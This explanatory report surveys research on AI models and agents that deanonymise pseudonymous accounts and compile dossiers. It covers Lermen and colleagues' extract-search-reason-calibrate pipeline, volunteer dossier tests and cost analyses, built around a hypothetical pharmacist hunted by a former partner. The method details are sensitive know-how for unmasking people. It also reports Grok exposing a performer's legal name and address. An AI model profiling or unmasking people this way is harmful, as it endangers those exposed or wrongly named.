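Models can also infer personal details from screenshots. *PriMobiBench* (2026) studies the screens that AI agents process when they operate someone's phone. Models used app icons, contacts, orders and search history to guess the user's interests, shopping habits, occupation and income. Weaker models did much better with facts stated on the screen than with facts they had to infer, but the gap was smaller for stronger models. Someone who posts a screenshot to ask for technical help may therefore reveal personal information unrelated to the problem.

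### Reordering a list of suspects

An uncertain guess can help identify someone if the searcher uses it to rank candidates. Suppose the searcher has a list of 13 pharmacists who live near the harbour, and a model estimates from greyheron's pictures that she is between 25 and 34. The searcher thinks this estimate is 75% likely to be right. Four of the pharmacists are in that age range, so each now has a 19% chance of being greyheron. Tarrick, who is 41, and the other eight share the remaining 25%, about 3% each.

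The searcher then finds that Tarrick once signed a petition to protect a marsh, a clue ten times more likely if she is greyheron than if someone else is. Her chance rises to 22%, and each of the four younger pharmacists falls to 15%. Tarrick is now at the top of the list even though she is outside the age range. If the searcher had crossed off everyone outside that range, no later clue could have put her back on the list.

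Ruling people out becomes riskier with each attribute used. If GPT-4V's scores on the Reddit pictures held for a new person, and its errors were independent, it would get sex, age, occupation, relationship status and income all right only 17% of the time. A searcher who required a match on all five would usually eliminate the right person. The true figure is probably somewhat higher than 17% because errors tend to occur together, as when a model mistakes a lecturer's room for a student's and gets the age, occupation and income wrong.

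Keeping several possible answers reduces this risk. In the text experiment by Staab and colleagues, GPT-4's top three guesses included the right answer 95.2% of the time, and its second or third guess was right in two-thirds of the cases where its first was wrong. A model might see the lanyard and the drug reference book on Tarrick's desk and suggest a nurse first and a pharmacist second. A searcher who kept only the first answer would check the nurses on the hospital's staff page and might mistake one of them for greyheron.

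## Matching pseudonymous accounts by their contents

Ranking 13 pharmacists on a ready-made list is easier than reading everything tidepool and thousands of other people have written and picking out the person who matches tidepool. Lermen and colleagues automated the harder task using text alone, and their study has the most detailed measurements so far of how often it succeeds.

Lermen and colleagues treat what people write about as the main evidence of who they are, because few people combine a hospital pharmacy job, a ferry journey and an interest in wading birds. Stylometry programs, like the one that compared 100,000 blogs, instead ignore the topic to isolate the author's writing habits.

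### Extract, search, reason, calibrate

The method has four stages. In the first, extraction, a language model reads an account's posts, discards generic remarks and writes a short profile of facts that might distinguish the person. Tidepool's profile might describe a hospital pharmacist in a harbour town who depends on a ferry. In the Reddit version, the model looks for traits that will still be true in another year, so it would leave out a cold or a week of bad shifts. Extraction gives ordinary prose some of the structure that a voter list already has.

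In the second stage, search, a program converts every profile into an embedding and finds those closest to the profile being matched. This takes little enough computation to cover tens of thousands of accounts, but it only produces a shortlist of possible matches. In a Reddit test with 10,000 candidates, the closest profile was the right one about 60% of the time, and the 15 closest included the right one about 80% of the time.

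A language model then reasons over the shortlist, which had 15 candidates in that test and 100 in another. It can detect when two profiles share an unusual detail or contradict each other, and it picks the most likely match. In some tests, a second, more expensive model then examines the chosen pair closely. It checks only one pair per target, which keeps the cost down.

The last stage, calibration, determines whether the best match is good enough to report. Embedding scores were nearly useless for this. The researchers mixed 5,000 accounts that had a match in the pool with 5,000 that didn't, then sorted them by their best similarity score. The accounts with a match ranked barely higher than the others.

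They therefore tried two other measures of confidence. In some tests, the model gave each match a score. In another, they ran a tournament in which a model compared two proposed matches at a time and chose the more plausible one. After 15 rounds, each match had a rating based on its wins and losses, like a chess player's. The operator then sets a threshold and ignores every match below it. A tournament needs many targets, so it would suit someone trying to unmask a whole forum but not someone looking for one person.

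### Tests with known answers

Researchers normally can't check a guess about the identity of someone who has never revealed their name, and even trying could harm that person. Lermen and colleagues avoided this problem in two ways.

The researchers first collected accounts whose owners had openly linked them to their real identities, then used a language model to remove those links. The model deleted names, usernames, personal websites and code repositories, and replaced the names of unique projects with general descriptions. It kept universities, interests, local businesses and the names of colleagues, since looking up any one of these would not lead directly to the account's owner.

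The other tests split one person's posts into two artificial accounts, either by forum or by date, and checked whether the method could reunite them. This provides thousands of pairs that are known to match. However, two halves of one account probably resemble each other more than a person's professional account resembles their secret one.

### From an account to a name

In the Hacker News experiment, which used the first approach, an agent searching the open web correctly named 226 of 338 people. Of the names it gave, 90% were correct (95% confidence interval 86% to 93%). Each attempt cost $1 to $4, so each correct name cost roughly $1.50 to $6.

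The agent did less well in two small Reddit tests. It correctly named 13 of 25 people who posted on academic forums and wrongly named five others. On a careers forum for software engineers, it named nine of 36 correctly and one wrongly, and abstained on the rest. Lermen and colleagues suggest that many of the careers posts were too generic to identify anyone once the direct identifiers were gone. A complaint about interviews, for example, would narrow down the candidates far less than a description of an unusual project.

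Lermen and colleagues also tested their agent on people who had not linked their words to their identities. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. The researcher Tianshi Li had already used an agent to identify six of 24 scientists from these transcripts. Lermen and colleagues tested theirs on 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. They judge that it named nine correctly. For two others, it named people whose academic profiles partly contradicted the transcripts, and it refused or abstained in the remaining 22 cases.

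CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online* reports this result as nine out of 125, which understates the agent's success rate because it attempted only 33. But the nine are less certain than the Hacker News results, since the researchers checked them by hand and had no confirmed answers to compare them with. Scientists are also unusually easy to find from a description of their work because they publish it under their own names.

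### From a name to an account

The next test ran in the opposite direction, as a search by Tarrick's former partner would. It started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for their owners' accounts among about 89,000 active Hacker News users.

With the threshold set for 99% precision, the full method found 45.1% of the accounts. The method once used on Netflix ratings, adapted to compare 332 attributes such as employers, cities and programming languages, found 0.1%, but it was a weak baseline because it was designed for film ratings, not careers. Comparing the full method with embedding search alone gives a clearer measure of the reasoning stage's contribution. Embedding search alone found 4.4%, so most of the gain came from having a model read the shortlist.

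The 45.1% recall is also sensitive to a few errors. It represents about 445 correct matches, and 99% precision allows only four wrong ones. One or two more near the top of the ranking could force the operator to raise the threshold and lose many correct matches. Lermen and colleagues report 33.0% recall for the same pool and precision in their analysis of pool size, without explaining the difference. The two recall figures at 90% precision are closer, at 54.2% and 55.2%.

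Enlarging the pool did surprisingly little harm. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. The researchers fitted a line to these and other measurements:

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of candidates)

Each tenfold increase in the pool therefore lowers the rate by about nine percentage points. Extrapolating the line gives 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million. A pool of 100 million is more than a thousand times larger than the largest one tested, and the identification forecasts by Rocher and colleagues were often badly wrong when extrapolated that far.

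### Film forums and divided histories

A search is much harder when an account reveals only one interest. Lermen and colleagues studied 9,781 Reddit users who had discussed films in both the site's largest film forum and at least one of five smaller ones. They kept only the film titles, estimated ratings, dates and some of the wording from each person's posts, then treated the posts in the largest forum and those in the smaller ones as separate accounts.

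The more films a user had discussed in both places, the more often the method found the match. At 90% precision, it correctly matched 3.1% of users with one shared film, 8.4% of those with two to four, 23.2% of those with five to nine and 48.1% of those with ten or more. Nearly half the users had only one shared film, so overall recall was 8.5%. The researchers had excluded users with no shared films, whom this method could not have matched.

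The last test divided people's Reddit histories by date. Each account had at least 100 comments before and after a one-year gap, which was there so that the two halves did not discuss the same news. The method had to match 5,000 of the earlier halves to their later halves in a pool of 10,000. This resembles the case of someone who abandons an account and starts a new one, although someone trying to escape an old identity might also avoid their old subjects.

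The table compares the full method with the adapted Netflix method in the three large tests.

| Test | Candidates | Netflix method: recall at 99% precision | Full method: recall at 99% precision | Full method: recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% | 54.2% |
| Film forums | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Reddit histories divided by date | 10,000 | 0.2% | 38.4% | 67.3% |

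The study's best-known result, from its abstract, is "up to 68% recall at 90% precision". Lermen and colleagues don't specify which experiment this refers to. The only matching figure is 68.3%, from the LinkedIn test with a pool of 1,000 candidates. The test on divided Reddit histories reached 67.3% with ten times as many candidates. The 68% is therefore a best case, and someone who posts only about films faces a much smaller risk.

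The tournament accounts for much of the Reddit result. Without it, recall at 90% precision fell to 47.8%. That figure is a better guide to what someone searching for a single person could achieve, because they would have no other matches to rank theirs against.

General-purpose agents can also carry out the original Netflix attack without a specially written program. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave agents a few ratings from one subscriber, with errors added to the scores and dates, and asked them to find that subscriber among 1,000. With two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% to 60.2% for the original method. Claude 4.5 succeeded 53.3% of the time, with large variations between runs, because it often failed to narrow the candidates to one. With four ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 94.8% of the time and Claude 4.5 97.3%, compared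 with 90.5% to 91.8% for the original method. With eight, every method succeeded at least 97% of the time, so the agents had a clear advantage only when they had few ratings.

### When most targets have no match

In all three large tests, every target had a match in the pool. The earlier example of 1,000 accounts showed that precision falls when most targets have no match, as would happen if someone compared a whole forum with a list of hospital employees.

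Lermen and colleagues express precision in terms of four quantities:

precision = πR ÷ (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of targets who have a match in the pool. Among those targets, R is recall and W is the share whom the program matches to the wrong person. F is the share of targets without a match for whom the program names someone.

In the LinkedIn test, R was 45.1%. A precision of 99% implies that W was about 0.46%, or 46 wrong matches per 10,000 targets. Every target in the test had a match, so the test could not measure F. If F equals W and the operator keeps the same threshold, a search for 10,000 people would produce the following results.

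| Share of targets with a match | Correct matches | Wrong matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4,510 | 46 | 99% |
| 10% | 451 | 46 | 91% |
| 1% | 45 | 46 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 46 | 9% |

When fewer targets have a matching account, the program makes the same number of mistakes but finds fewer correct matches, so its precision falls. If only one target in 100 had a match, a system with 99% precision in the laboratory would be wrong in about half the matches it proposed.

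Even this may be too optimistic. In the LinkedIn test, the program matched 45.1% of people correctly, so all its mistakes came from the other 54.9%. If the right accounts were missing from the pool, the program could mismatch anyone. If the error rate among those 54.9% applied to everyone without a match in the pool, F would be about 0.83%, and precision would fall to about 35% when one target in 100 had a match.

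The researchers analysed this problem with the Reddit histories, using the version of the method without the tournament. They added 5,000 people who had no match so that they could measure F directly. The table above shows how precision falls when the threshold is fixed. The researchers instead raised the threshold to keep precision at 90%, and calculated that recall would never fall below about 9%, even if only one target in 10,000 had a match.

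The two calculations are compatible, because an operator can avoid most mistakes by naming only the people who stand out most. But 5,000 people are too few to support the claim about one in 10,000. Suppose an operator searches for a million people, 100 of whom have a match. A recall of 9% yields nine correct names, so 90% precision allows only one mistake among the other 999,900 people. Even if the program made no mistakes in a test of 5,000 people without a match, its true error rate could be as high as about 0.06%, by the usual statistical rule. That would mean about 600 wrong names alongside the nine correct ones.

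The result is more reliable when matches are more common. If one target in 100 has a match, the same worst case gives a precision of about 60%, and if one in ten does, precision stays above 90%. Both figures assume that the program rarely matches someone in the pool to the wrong account. The analysis shows that a cautious operator could find some of the most recognisable people in a large crowd, but it does not establish how many others the operator would misidentify.

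A low base rate offers Tarrick little protection from her former partner. He is looking only for her, knows her well, and may have good reason to believe she posts on a forum for health workers. If there is a 50% chance that she has an account in the pool, precision is about 98% under the first set of assumptions. The base-rate problem mainly affects people who try to unmask everyone at once, such as an employer screening a forum for its staff.

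### People who are trying to hide

The most common objection to the study is that its subjects were not trying to hide their identities. Someone who puts a LinkedIn address on a Hacker News page has no reason to be vague about their job, and removing the address afterwards doesn't make their other posts less revealing. Lermen and colleagues accept this. For ethical reasons, they did not try to identify anyone who was really pseudonymous on Reddit or Hacker News, so their method's recall for such people is unknown and probably lower.

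They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to other people, since a well-calibrated system shouldn't make more mistakes about a typical internet user. That seems reasonable, but precision may not carry over. If careful people reveal so little that recall drops from 45.1% to 4.5%, and the program makes as many wrong guesses as before, precision falls from 99% to 91%. A shortage of matches lowers precision in the same way, and a search for careful people could easily have both problems.

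A reader raised the same objection below Lermen and colleagues' online summary of the study. One reply was that the scientists' interviews came closest to a proper test, because Anthropic had redacted them before publication. That is a fair point, but the scientists were willing to discuss their research in detail with an interviewer, which a whistleblower would avoid.

Ko and colleagues tested whether an AI agent with web access could identify people who had not revealed who they were. They used search histories that AOL, an internet company, released in 2006 without its customers' names. After removing histories in which people had searched for their own names or pasted in their CVs, they chose 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. The agent identified ten of the people, and the researchers found public evidence to support each name.

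Those ten cases show that accounts can be at risk even when they aren't openly linked. But they don't establish a general success rate, because Ko and colleagues picked clue-rich histories from a collection of about 1.6 million. Public evidence that fits a search history is also weaker than confirmation from the person. And people search for things they would never post on a forum, so tidepool's posts might give an agent fewer clues than her searches would.

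Luc Rocher, who led the work on forecasting identification in larger crowds, objects that Lermen and colleagues used carefully prepared data in laboratory conditions. In *Ai agents unmask anonymous online accounts* (2026), Rocher argues that AI agents "remain far from what humans can do" and worries that people will conclude that privacy is dead. Rocher points out that the inventor of Bitcoin, known only as Satoshi Nakamoto, has remained unidentified for more than a decade.

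Nakamoto is an extreme case, someone who took great care and whom many skilled people have failed to find. Lermen and colleagues claim only that a model can use the same clues as an investigator, at a much lower cost. Paleka told CyberScoop that people whose safety depends on nobody spending hours or days investigating them can no longer rely on that. The same group later compared agents directly with professional investigators in its study of AI-written dossiers. Nakamoto's case still suggests that cheap labour does not help much when the clues are missing.

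Real cases of exposure are hard to interpret. CyberScoop reports that Grok revealed the legal name and address of a pornographic performer who had used a stage name since 2012. The performer said the legal name had not been public before. It is unclear whether Grok inferred the name from scattered clues or copied it from an obscure page, and only inference would be evidence of the ability that Lermen and colleagues tested.

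### Recognition or reasoning

Another objection is that the answers may have been in the models' training data, which for most large models probably includes Reddit and Hacker News posts. A model trained on an account with its LinkedIn link still in place might have memorised the connection, and removing the link from the test would not prevent the model from using it.

Lermen and colleagues respond that results improved when they let the model reason for longer, which would be unnecessary if it simply remembered the answer. On the film forums, more reasoning raised recall at 90% precision from 5.2% to 8.5%. The evidence is mixed for the LinkedIn test, where memory could help most. More reasoning raised recall there from 36.0% to 45.1% at 99% precision, but slightly lowered it at 90% precision. The researchers also suspect that LinkedIn profiles are missing from most training data.

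Models can identify some writers from their prose. Werdmüller reports in *Claude Opus can now identify an author from their writing* that the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Claude Opus 4.7 a 125-word passage from an unpublished essay, and it listed her as the most likely author. Werdmüller repeated the test with a few paragraphs from an essay, using an unconnected account, and Claude again gave the right name. Its stated reasons included the passage's subjects and political concerns as well as its style.

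Both are public writers whose signed work is probably in a model's training data, so these examples have little bearing on Tarrick, who may never have published anything. But they suggest a separate risk for people who write publicly under their own names and privately under a pseudonym, since a model might identify them without searching. Lermen and colleagues similarly argue that memorisation would not make the threat less real for users of the sites that models train on. However, it would make the results a poor guide to other sites.

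### What pictures might add

Lermen and colleagues used only text, so their method would miss most of what greyheron reveals. The harbour, the lanyard and the drug reference book appear in her photographs, and her captions may contain only the names of birds. In principle, a vision-language model could list these details during the extraction stage, and the other three stages could work as before. Her profile would then match tidepool's on occupation and kind of town.

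The nearest published test of this idea comes from research on human trafficking. In *MATCHED*, Saxena, Bashpole and colleagues (2024) wanted to help police find advertisements placed by the same person or group. They collected 27,619 texts and 55,115 images from escort advertisements on the website Backpage, posted in seven American cities in 2015 and 2016. They used shared phone numbers to group the advertisements by advertiser, then hid the numbers and trained programs to recognise each advertiser.

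The programs learned writing habits, and photographic habits such as backgrounds, lighting and the placement of objects. Just over half the images showed a face. The researchers measured success with the F1 score, averaged so that every advertiser counts equally. The best text program scored 0.65 and the image programs about 0.64. A program that used both text and images scored 0.98.

That jump probably exaggerates the value of pictures. The 0.98 comes from a test in which the program only had to choose among advertisers in its training data. The researchers also paired each text with every image in its advertisement, so an advertisement with five images became five examples, and they suggest that this helped the combined program. Near-identical advertisements remained in the data too, and if versions of one appeared in both the training and test examples, the program could have recognised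 a text or picture from its training.

The gain from adding images to text was much smaller, about five percentage points on the main retrieval score, when the programs had to retrieve other advertisements by the same advertiser. This task, which can include advertisers the programs have never studied, is closer to linking tidepool to greyheron. But all the advertisements came from one website and had the same purpose, whereas Tarrick uses one account to discuss hospital wards and the other to discuss birds. Backpage advertisers also sometimes reused pictures. *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning* (Saxena, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, leaves testing the programs on several marketplaces and on more recent data to future research.

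A program that finds traffickers in this way could also link the accounts of sex workers who advertise independently and keep their working names separate from the rest of their lives. Saxena and colleagues did not release their models, and they restrict access to the full data. They advise police to treat a match as a lead, not as evidence on its own.

*SocialPersona* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a newer collection of more ordinary content, with posts and pictures from 171 everyday social media users, and tested how well models could infer their interests. Text and images provided complementary evidence, which supports the idea that a profile based on both would be more distinctive. But the study didn't test whether models could tell that two accounts belonged to the same person, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that combining text and images over a long period remains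 difficult.

Pictures might help most at the end of the process, as a check on matches already found from text. In the case where one target in 100 has a match, the program returns 45 correct names and 46 wrong ones. Suppose that in a third of these pairs, both the account and the named person's profile include a clear photograph of their owner. A good face matcher would confirm nearly all of the 15 correct pairs and reject nearly all of the 15 wrong ones. The operator could then be almost certain of 15 names, while the other 61 would still be about as likely to be wrong as right. False matches are a problem when searching a billion images, but they would be rare with so few faces to compare.

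The one-third in that example is invented, because nobody seems to have published the real figure. There also appears to be no published test of how much profile pictures or posted photographs help a vision-language model match ordinary pseudonymous accounts to each other or to a legal name. Nobody has measured how often pictures would mislead the model, for example when two strangers use the same cartoon as a profile picture or when greyheron posts a photograph of a friend.

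## AI agents that investigate a person

In their largest tests, Lermen and colleagues chose among profiles they had already collected. An agent can instead gather its own material, using what it finds at each step to decide where to look next. It can start from a pseudonym or a legal name. If it makes a mistake in one link, it can carry that mistake into all the others.

### Propose, search, check, revise, report

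Suppose someone asks an agent to identify the person who posts as tidepool. The agent reads the posts and notes that the writer is a hospital pharmacist who depends on a ferry. It proposes a town that has both a hospital and a ferry, searches for the hospital's pharmacists and finds three names. To choose among them, it needs a detail that differs between them. Tidepool once recalled the winter after she qualified, and a professional register shows that one of the three qualified much too recently to have written that, so the agent rules her out.

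The agent then checks the town itself. Tidepool complained about a cancelled ferry on a particular Friday, but this town's ferry ran normally that day. Both remaining candidates now look doubtful, because they came from the same guess about the town. The agent should now try another harbour and start a new list, but a poor one will dismiss the discrepancy and keep the better of the two candidates. Once a candidate has passed the checks, or the budget has run out, the agent either reports a name with the evidence for it or abstains.

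*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes AutoProfiler, a system that divides the work of profiling a person among four agents. One agent, the Strategist, coordinates the others as they repeatedly retrieve material, infer personal facts from it and refine the results. The agents exchange findings in a fixed format with labelled fields, so later steps can extract a fact without interpreting prose. AutoProfiler infers details such as occupation, health conditions and relationships, and it worked more than 120 times faster than human profilers at a fiftieth of the cost. It produces only a profile, which a searcher who wants a legal name must still match to a person.

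Cross-checking helps only if the sources are independent. Suppose an agent gives a 50% chance that a candidate lives in a certain street, and a people-search site that is right four times in five confirms it. The odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80%. Three independent sites of the same quality would raise them to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or about 98%. But if all three bought the same record from one supplier, they count as one source, and the chance is still 80%. An agent that counts web pages instead of original sources will be far too confident.

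### How one wrong link spreads

Suppose the agent wrongly decides that greyheron is one of Tarrick's colleagues, a nurse who also watches birds. It treats every greyheron photograph as evidence about the nurse. It assumes the harbour view from greyheron's desk is the view from the nurse's flat, so when it finds three people with the nurse's name, it picks the one with a harbour address. It infers the nurse's working hours from the pictures greyheron took at the end of a shift. The address and daily routine in its report fit together only because both rest on the same wrong guess.

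An average error rate does not show whether errors are spread across many dossiers or concentrated in a few. If a dossier contains 20 facts from 20 unrelated pages, each with a 10% chance of being about the wrong person, two facts are wrong on average and the chance that all 20 are wrong is negligible. If all 20 facts instead come from one account, which has a 10% chance of belonging to someone else, the average is still two wrong facts per dossier, but nine dossiers in ten contain none and one in ten contains 20. A reader of that dossier may see no contradiction, since all the facts describe one real person.

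An agent can limit the damage from wrongly linking an account to a person by recording which link each fact depends on. For example, if it has linked the account greyheron to a nurse and later discovers that greyheron photographed a marsh while the nurse was at a conference abroad, it can withdraw everything it learned through that account. If it had kept only its conclusions, it couldn't tell which ones to withdraw.

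### Dossiers on 140 volunteers

Paleka and colleagues tested an agent on people who had agreed to let it investigate them. According to *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on the study, the agent started with a person's name and enough other information to distinguish them from people with the same name. It searched social networks, public registers, websites, photographs and commercial databases. It had no access to closed government or company systems, but the databases included services that search data from past leaks. Anyone can query these sources, though most people would not think of all of them as public.

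The team produced dossiers on about 140 volunteers. The average dossier had about 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. Eighty-nine volunteers read theirs in full and completed a questionnaire. They rated the dossiers' accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. Their median estimate of the time a person would need to do the same work was 30 hours, which would cost about $2,200 at professional rates. Twelve percent doubted that a professional could do it at all. These estimates are rough, because few people know how long an investigation takes.

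About 80% of the 89 volunteers saw at least one finding they thought would be very hard to make, and the median number of surprising findings was 11. In one case, the agent compared the dates of two relationships and revealed an affair that the volunteer had thought was well hidden. In another, it worked out a home address from an email domain that encoded the street and house number. The volunteer believed the address appeared nowhere on the internet. The agent also inferred people's time zones from programming tools' records of each change to software.

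Some of the information came from details that relatives and acquaintances had posted online. One volunteer was surprised that the agent had identified their father, because neither of them had ever mentioned the relationship publicly. Someone in Tarrick's position cannot control what her cousin writes under a family photograph. The dossiers also exposed people who had not volunteered, such as former partners and a relative in a psychiatric institution. Of the volunteers, 27% rated the potential harm from the information as high.

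The 89 people who completed the questionnaire may not be typical, even of the volunteers. About a third of those investigated did not complete it, perhaps because they found their dossiers dull or upsetting, and these two explanations would bias the results in opposite directions. The software records suggest that some volunteers were programmers, who leave more technical traces than most people. The accuracy rating also resembles precision more than recall.

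爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, says the researchers did not release the agent. They want AI companies to test models for this ability before release, as the companies do for skill at cyberattacks. After seeing what the agent could do, 42% of the volunteers thought AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, and 14% thought they should usually help.

### Errors in the dossiers

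Almost 97% of the volunteers who completed the questionnaire (86 people) found at least one error in their dossier. This is compatible with an accuracy score of 8.2, because a long dossier is likely to contain an error even if only a small share of its statements are false. In a closer analysis of the dossiers on 20 volunteers, about 3% of the statements were false and another 2% could be neither confirmed nor ruled out. If each statement has an independent 3% chance of being false, a dossier with 115 statements has about a 97% chance of containing at least one false statement (1 − 0.97¹¹⁵ ≈ 0.97). A 12,800-word document could easily contain more statements than that.

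Most of the errors were probably minor, but 爱范儿 reports that 13% of the false statements assessed could have caused serious harm. A dossier of 200 statements would contain six false ones on average, and if the harmful errors are spread evenly, about 54% of such dossiers would contain at least one harmful error. The true share may be lower, because errors cluster when they come from the same wrong link.

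In one such mistake, the agent took a Facebook page that a family had made for its cat to be the profile of a volunteer's sister. An agent that kept following the page could have given this sister a birthday, a home town and a circle of friends. The volunteer could see the mistake at once, but an employer reading the same dossier might not, particularly if the rest was right.

Another dossier wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, and the volunteer said that such an accusation could ruin a career. This error differs from the cat's page because an agent can find the right person and the right records and still draw an unfair conclusion, for example by treating a missing web page as proof that someone never won a prize. Antipov warns that such conclusions are especially dangerous when people treat a detailed, persuasive dossier as a verified document.

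The volunteers were also unusually well placed to catch errors because they knew their own histories, although even they might not recognise a false statement about a distant relative. A stranger who commissions a dossier can only compare it with other sources, which the agent may already have used. Cross-checking does catch some falsehoods. In a decoy test, it caught details that a volunteer had planted to mislead the agent.

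### Three professional investigators

The researchers also compared the agent with three professional private investigators, who charged an average of $72 an hour. The agent and the investigators had to answer a total of 88 questions about seven volunteers, covering subjects such as family ties, relationships and where the person lived. The investigators could use their normal tools, paid databases and AI services.

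The investigators answered 55% of the questions correctly, in about four hours per case and at an average cost of $284. The agent reached the same score for $16. With an average budget of $70, it answered 78% correctly. It also answered 15 questions that none of the investigators could answer.

With 88 questions about seven people, each case had an average of 12.6 questions, which gives the following costs per correct answer.

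| Investigator | Average cost per person | Correct answers | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | $284 | 55% | $41 |
| Agent, smaller budget | $16 | 55% | $2.30 |
| Agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% | $7.10 |

The agent's later answers cost much more than its first ones. The extra $54 per person bought about 2.9 more correct answers, at roughly $19 each. That is still less than half of what the professionals' answers cost, but the increase suggests that the agent found the easy facts quickly and that raising the budget again might achieve little.

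The conditions favoured the agent. The investigators could not interview witnesses, visit places or use some offline sources, as they normally would. One conversation with a neighbour might establish whether two people live together, which could take an agent hours of indirect searching. The investigators might also have answered more questions if given eight hours per case, just as the agent answered more with a larger budget. The comparison shows that the agent was much cheaper at online research, which is only part of an investigator's job.

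Seven people are also a small sample. Each accounts for about a seventh of the questions, so one volunteer with an unusually revealing online history could raise the agent's total by several percentage points. A score of 78% also does not show whether the other answers were blank or wrong. A person who orders an investigation can tolerate blanks, but a wrong answer about where someone lives could send a stalker to another family's home.

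Even with these limits, the agent's lower price matters for mass profiling. Investigators who spent four hours on each of a million people would need 4 million hours, a year's full-time work for more than 2,000 people, and would charge $284 million. At the smaller budget, the agent would cost $16 million, and the operator would not have to find and train investigators or trust them to keep quiet. An employer could use the agent to answer the same questions about 500 employees for $8,000.

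### What the photographs contributed

The agent examined photographs among other sources, and the dossiers contained an average of 12 each. But the number of pictures is a poor measure of how much they contributed. A portrait copied from a staff page shows the reader what someone looks like but gives the agent no new information, while a single picture of a front door might confirm an address. The agent made some of its most striking findings without pictures. It got the home address from an email domain and the time zones from software records. To measure how much photographs help, researchers would have to give the agent the same questions with and without them.

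Research on the separate links suggests that a photograph would help an agent that starts with a name distinguish its target from a namesake of a different age. A picture of a recognisable street can support or contradict an address from a people-search site. Comparing faces is less reliable unless the agent can use a dedicated matcher.

A wrong photograph can also do more harm than a wrong sentence. If the agent put a portrait of another woman with the same name into a dossier on Tarrick, the reader would look for the wrong woman even if everything in the text were true. The agent might then use that portrait in further searches and add the other woman's accounts to the dossier.

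### Finding an account or unmasking its owner

The dossier experiment began with people's legal names, as a search by Tarrick's former partner would. 爱范儿 reports that the agent found an anonymous social media account that one volunteer had long used. Searching from a name to an account reveals the same link as searching from the account to the name, but the two searches are not equally hard.

An agent can use a name to find a person's age, employer, school and relatives, then compare any account it finds with these facts. A searcher who has only tidepool's posts must first infer such facts from what she mentions, but already knows that the account exists. Her former partner, who starts with her name, doesn't know this, and if his agent finds nothing, she may still have a well-hidden account.

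The 78% score therefore does not measure the share of pseudonymous people whom an agent can unmask. The 67% recall in the Hacker News experiment by Lermen and colleagues is a better guide to that, though probably still too high. The 78% score also does not measure the share of hidden accounts that an agent can find from a name. To calculate that, researchers would need to know every pseudonymous account the volunteers had, including the ones the agent missed.

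An operator could use one agent to name an account's owner and another to write a dossier on that person. Based on the Hacker News figures, the first agent would produce 251 names, 25 of them wrong. Dossiers on all 251 people would cost about $25,000, and 25 would describe people unconnected to the accounts. Those 25 could be just as accurate as the others about their subjects' jobs, homes and families, so an accurate dossier does not prove that the operator has identified the right person.

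The second agent could catch some of these mistakes if the operator told it to compare its findings with the original posts. A long dossier gives it more chances to find a contradiction, such as a wedding on a day when the account's owner was complaining about a night shift. The agent must look for contradictions, because if it looks only for similarities, it will find some between almost any two people in the same profession.

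### The cost of a correct name

The cost of an attempt understates the cost of a correct identification, because the operator also pays for the failures:

cost per correct identification = cost per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

In the Hacker News experiment, each attempt cost $1 to $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct name. On the careers forum, only 25% of attempts succeeded, so each correct name cost $4 to $16 if the attempts cost the same. If only one attempt in 100 succeeded, each correct name would cost $100 to $400.

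An operator who needs to be sure must also pay someone to check the names. At 90% precision, the checker has to examine an average of 1.11 names for each correct one, and at 50% precision, two. The full cost is therefore:

cost per confirmed identification = (cost per attempt ÷ share that succeed) + (cost per check ÷ precision)

Suppose each check takes half an hour, costs $36 at the investigators' average rate, and always gives the right answer. The first two rows of the table use the experimental results, and the last two use invented figures to show what happens when few of the accounts can be identified.

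| Accounts searched | Attempts that succeed | Precision | Agent's cost | Checking cost | Total per confirmed name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News | 67% | 90% | $1.50–$6 | $40 | $41–$46 |
| Careers forum | 25% | 90% | $4–$16 | $40 | $44–$56 |
| Few identifiable | 1% | 50% | $100–$400 | $72 | $172–$472 |
| Very few identifiable | 0.1% | 9% | $1,000–$4,000 | $400 | $1,400–$4,400 |

When the agent often succeeds, human checking accounts for nearly all the spending, which gives operators a strong incentive to skip it. Skipping it saves about $40 per name but leaves one name in ten wrong, and the people wrongly named suffer most of the harm. When the agent rarely succeeds, its failed attempts account for most of the spending, and unmasking a whole forum of careful people becomes expensive again.

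These are averages for someone who searches for many people. Tarrick's former partner would pay only a few dollars per attempt, and he could try again whenever she posted more or a better model appeared. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once and would cost at most $80 at the Hacker News prices. The real chance would be lower because repeated attempts would share many of the same clues, but new posts and new models would make up some of the difference.

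### Agents for official investigators

InquiryIQ, which Clearview is testing, is an agent of this kind. Gulf News' *Clearview tests tool that can find possible addresses, employers, aliases, social accounts* explains that such a tool could start a much wider investigation from one photograph. With Clearview's existing service, an officer has to read the matching pages and decide what to look up next. An agent could do that work automatically, much as I-XRAY did.

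Paleka and colleagues gave their dossier agent a name, but InquiryIQ starts with a stranger's photograph and depends on the face match to identify the person. Clearview says its collection holds more than 70 billion images, according to Biometric Update, and in a collection that large even very accurate software can return several false matches. An agent that followed a false match could return the look-alike's address and employer instead.

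Gulf News similarly warns that one incorrect link could give an investigator a convincing profile with wrong conclusions. The investigator may also be less likely to notice the error, because a finished profile may show only the conclusion. Someone who opens the matching pages one by one might see that the man in one of the photographs is ten years too old.

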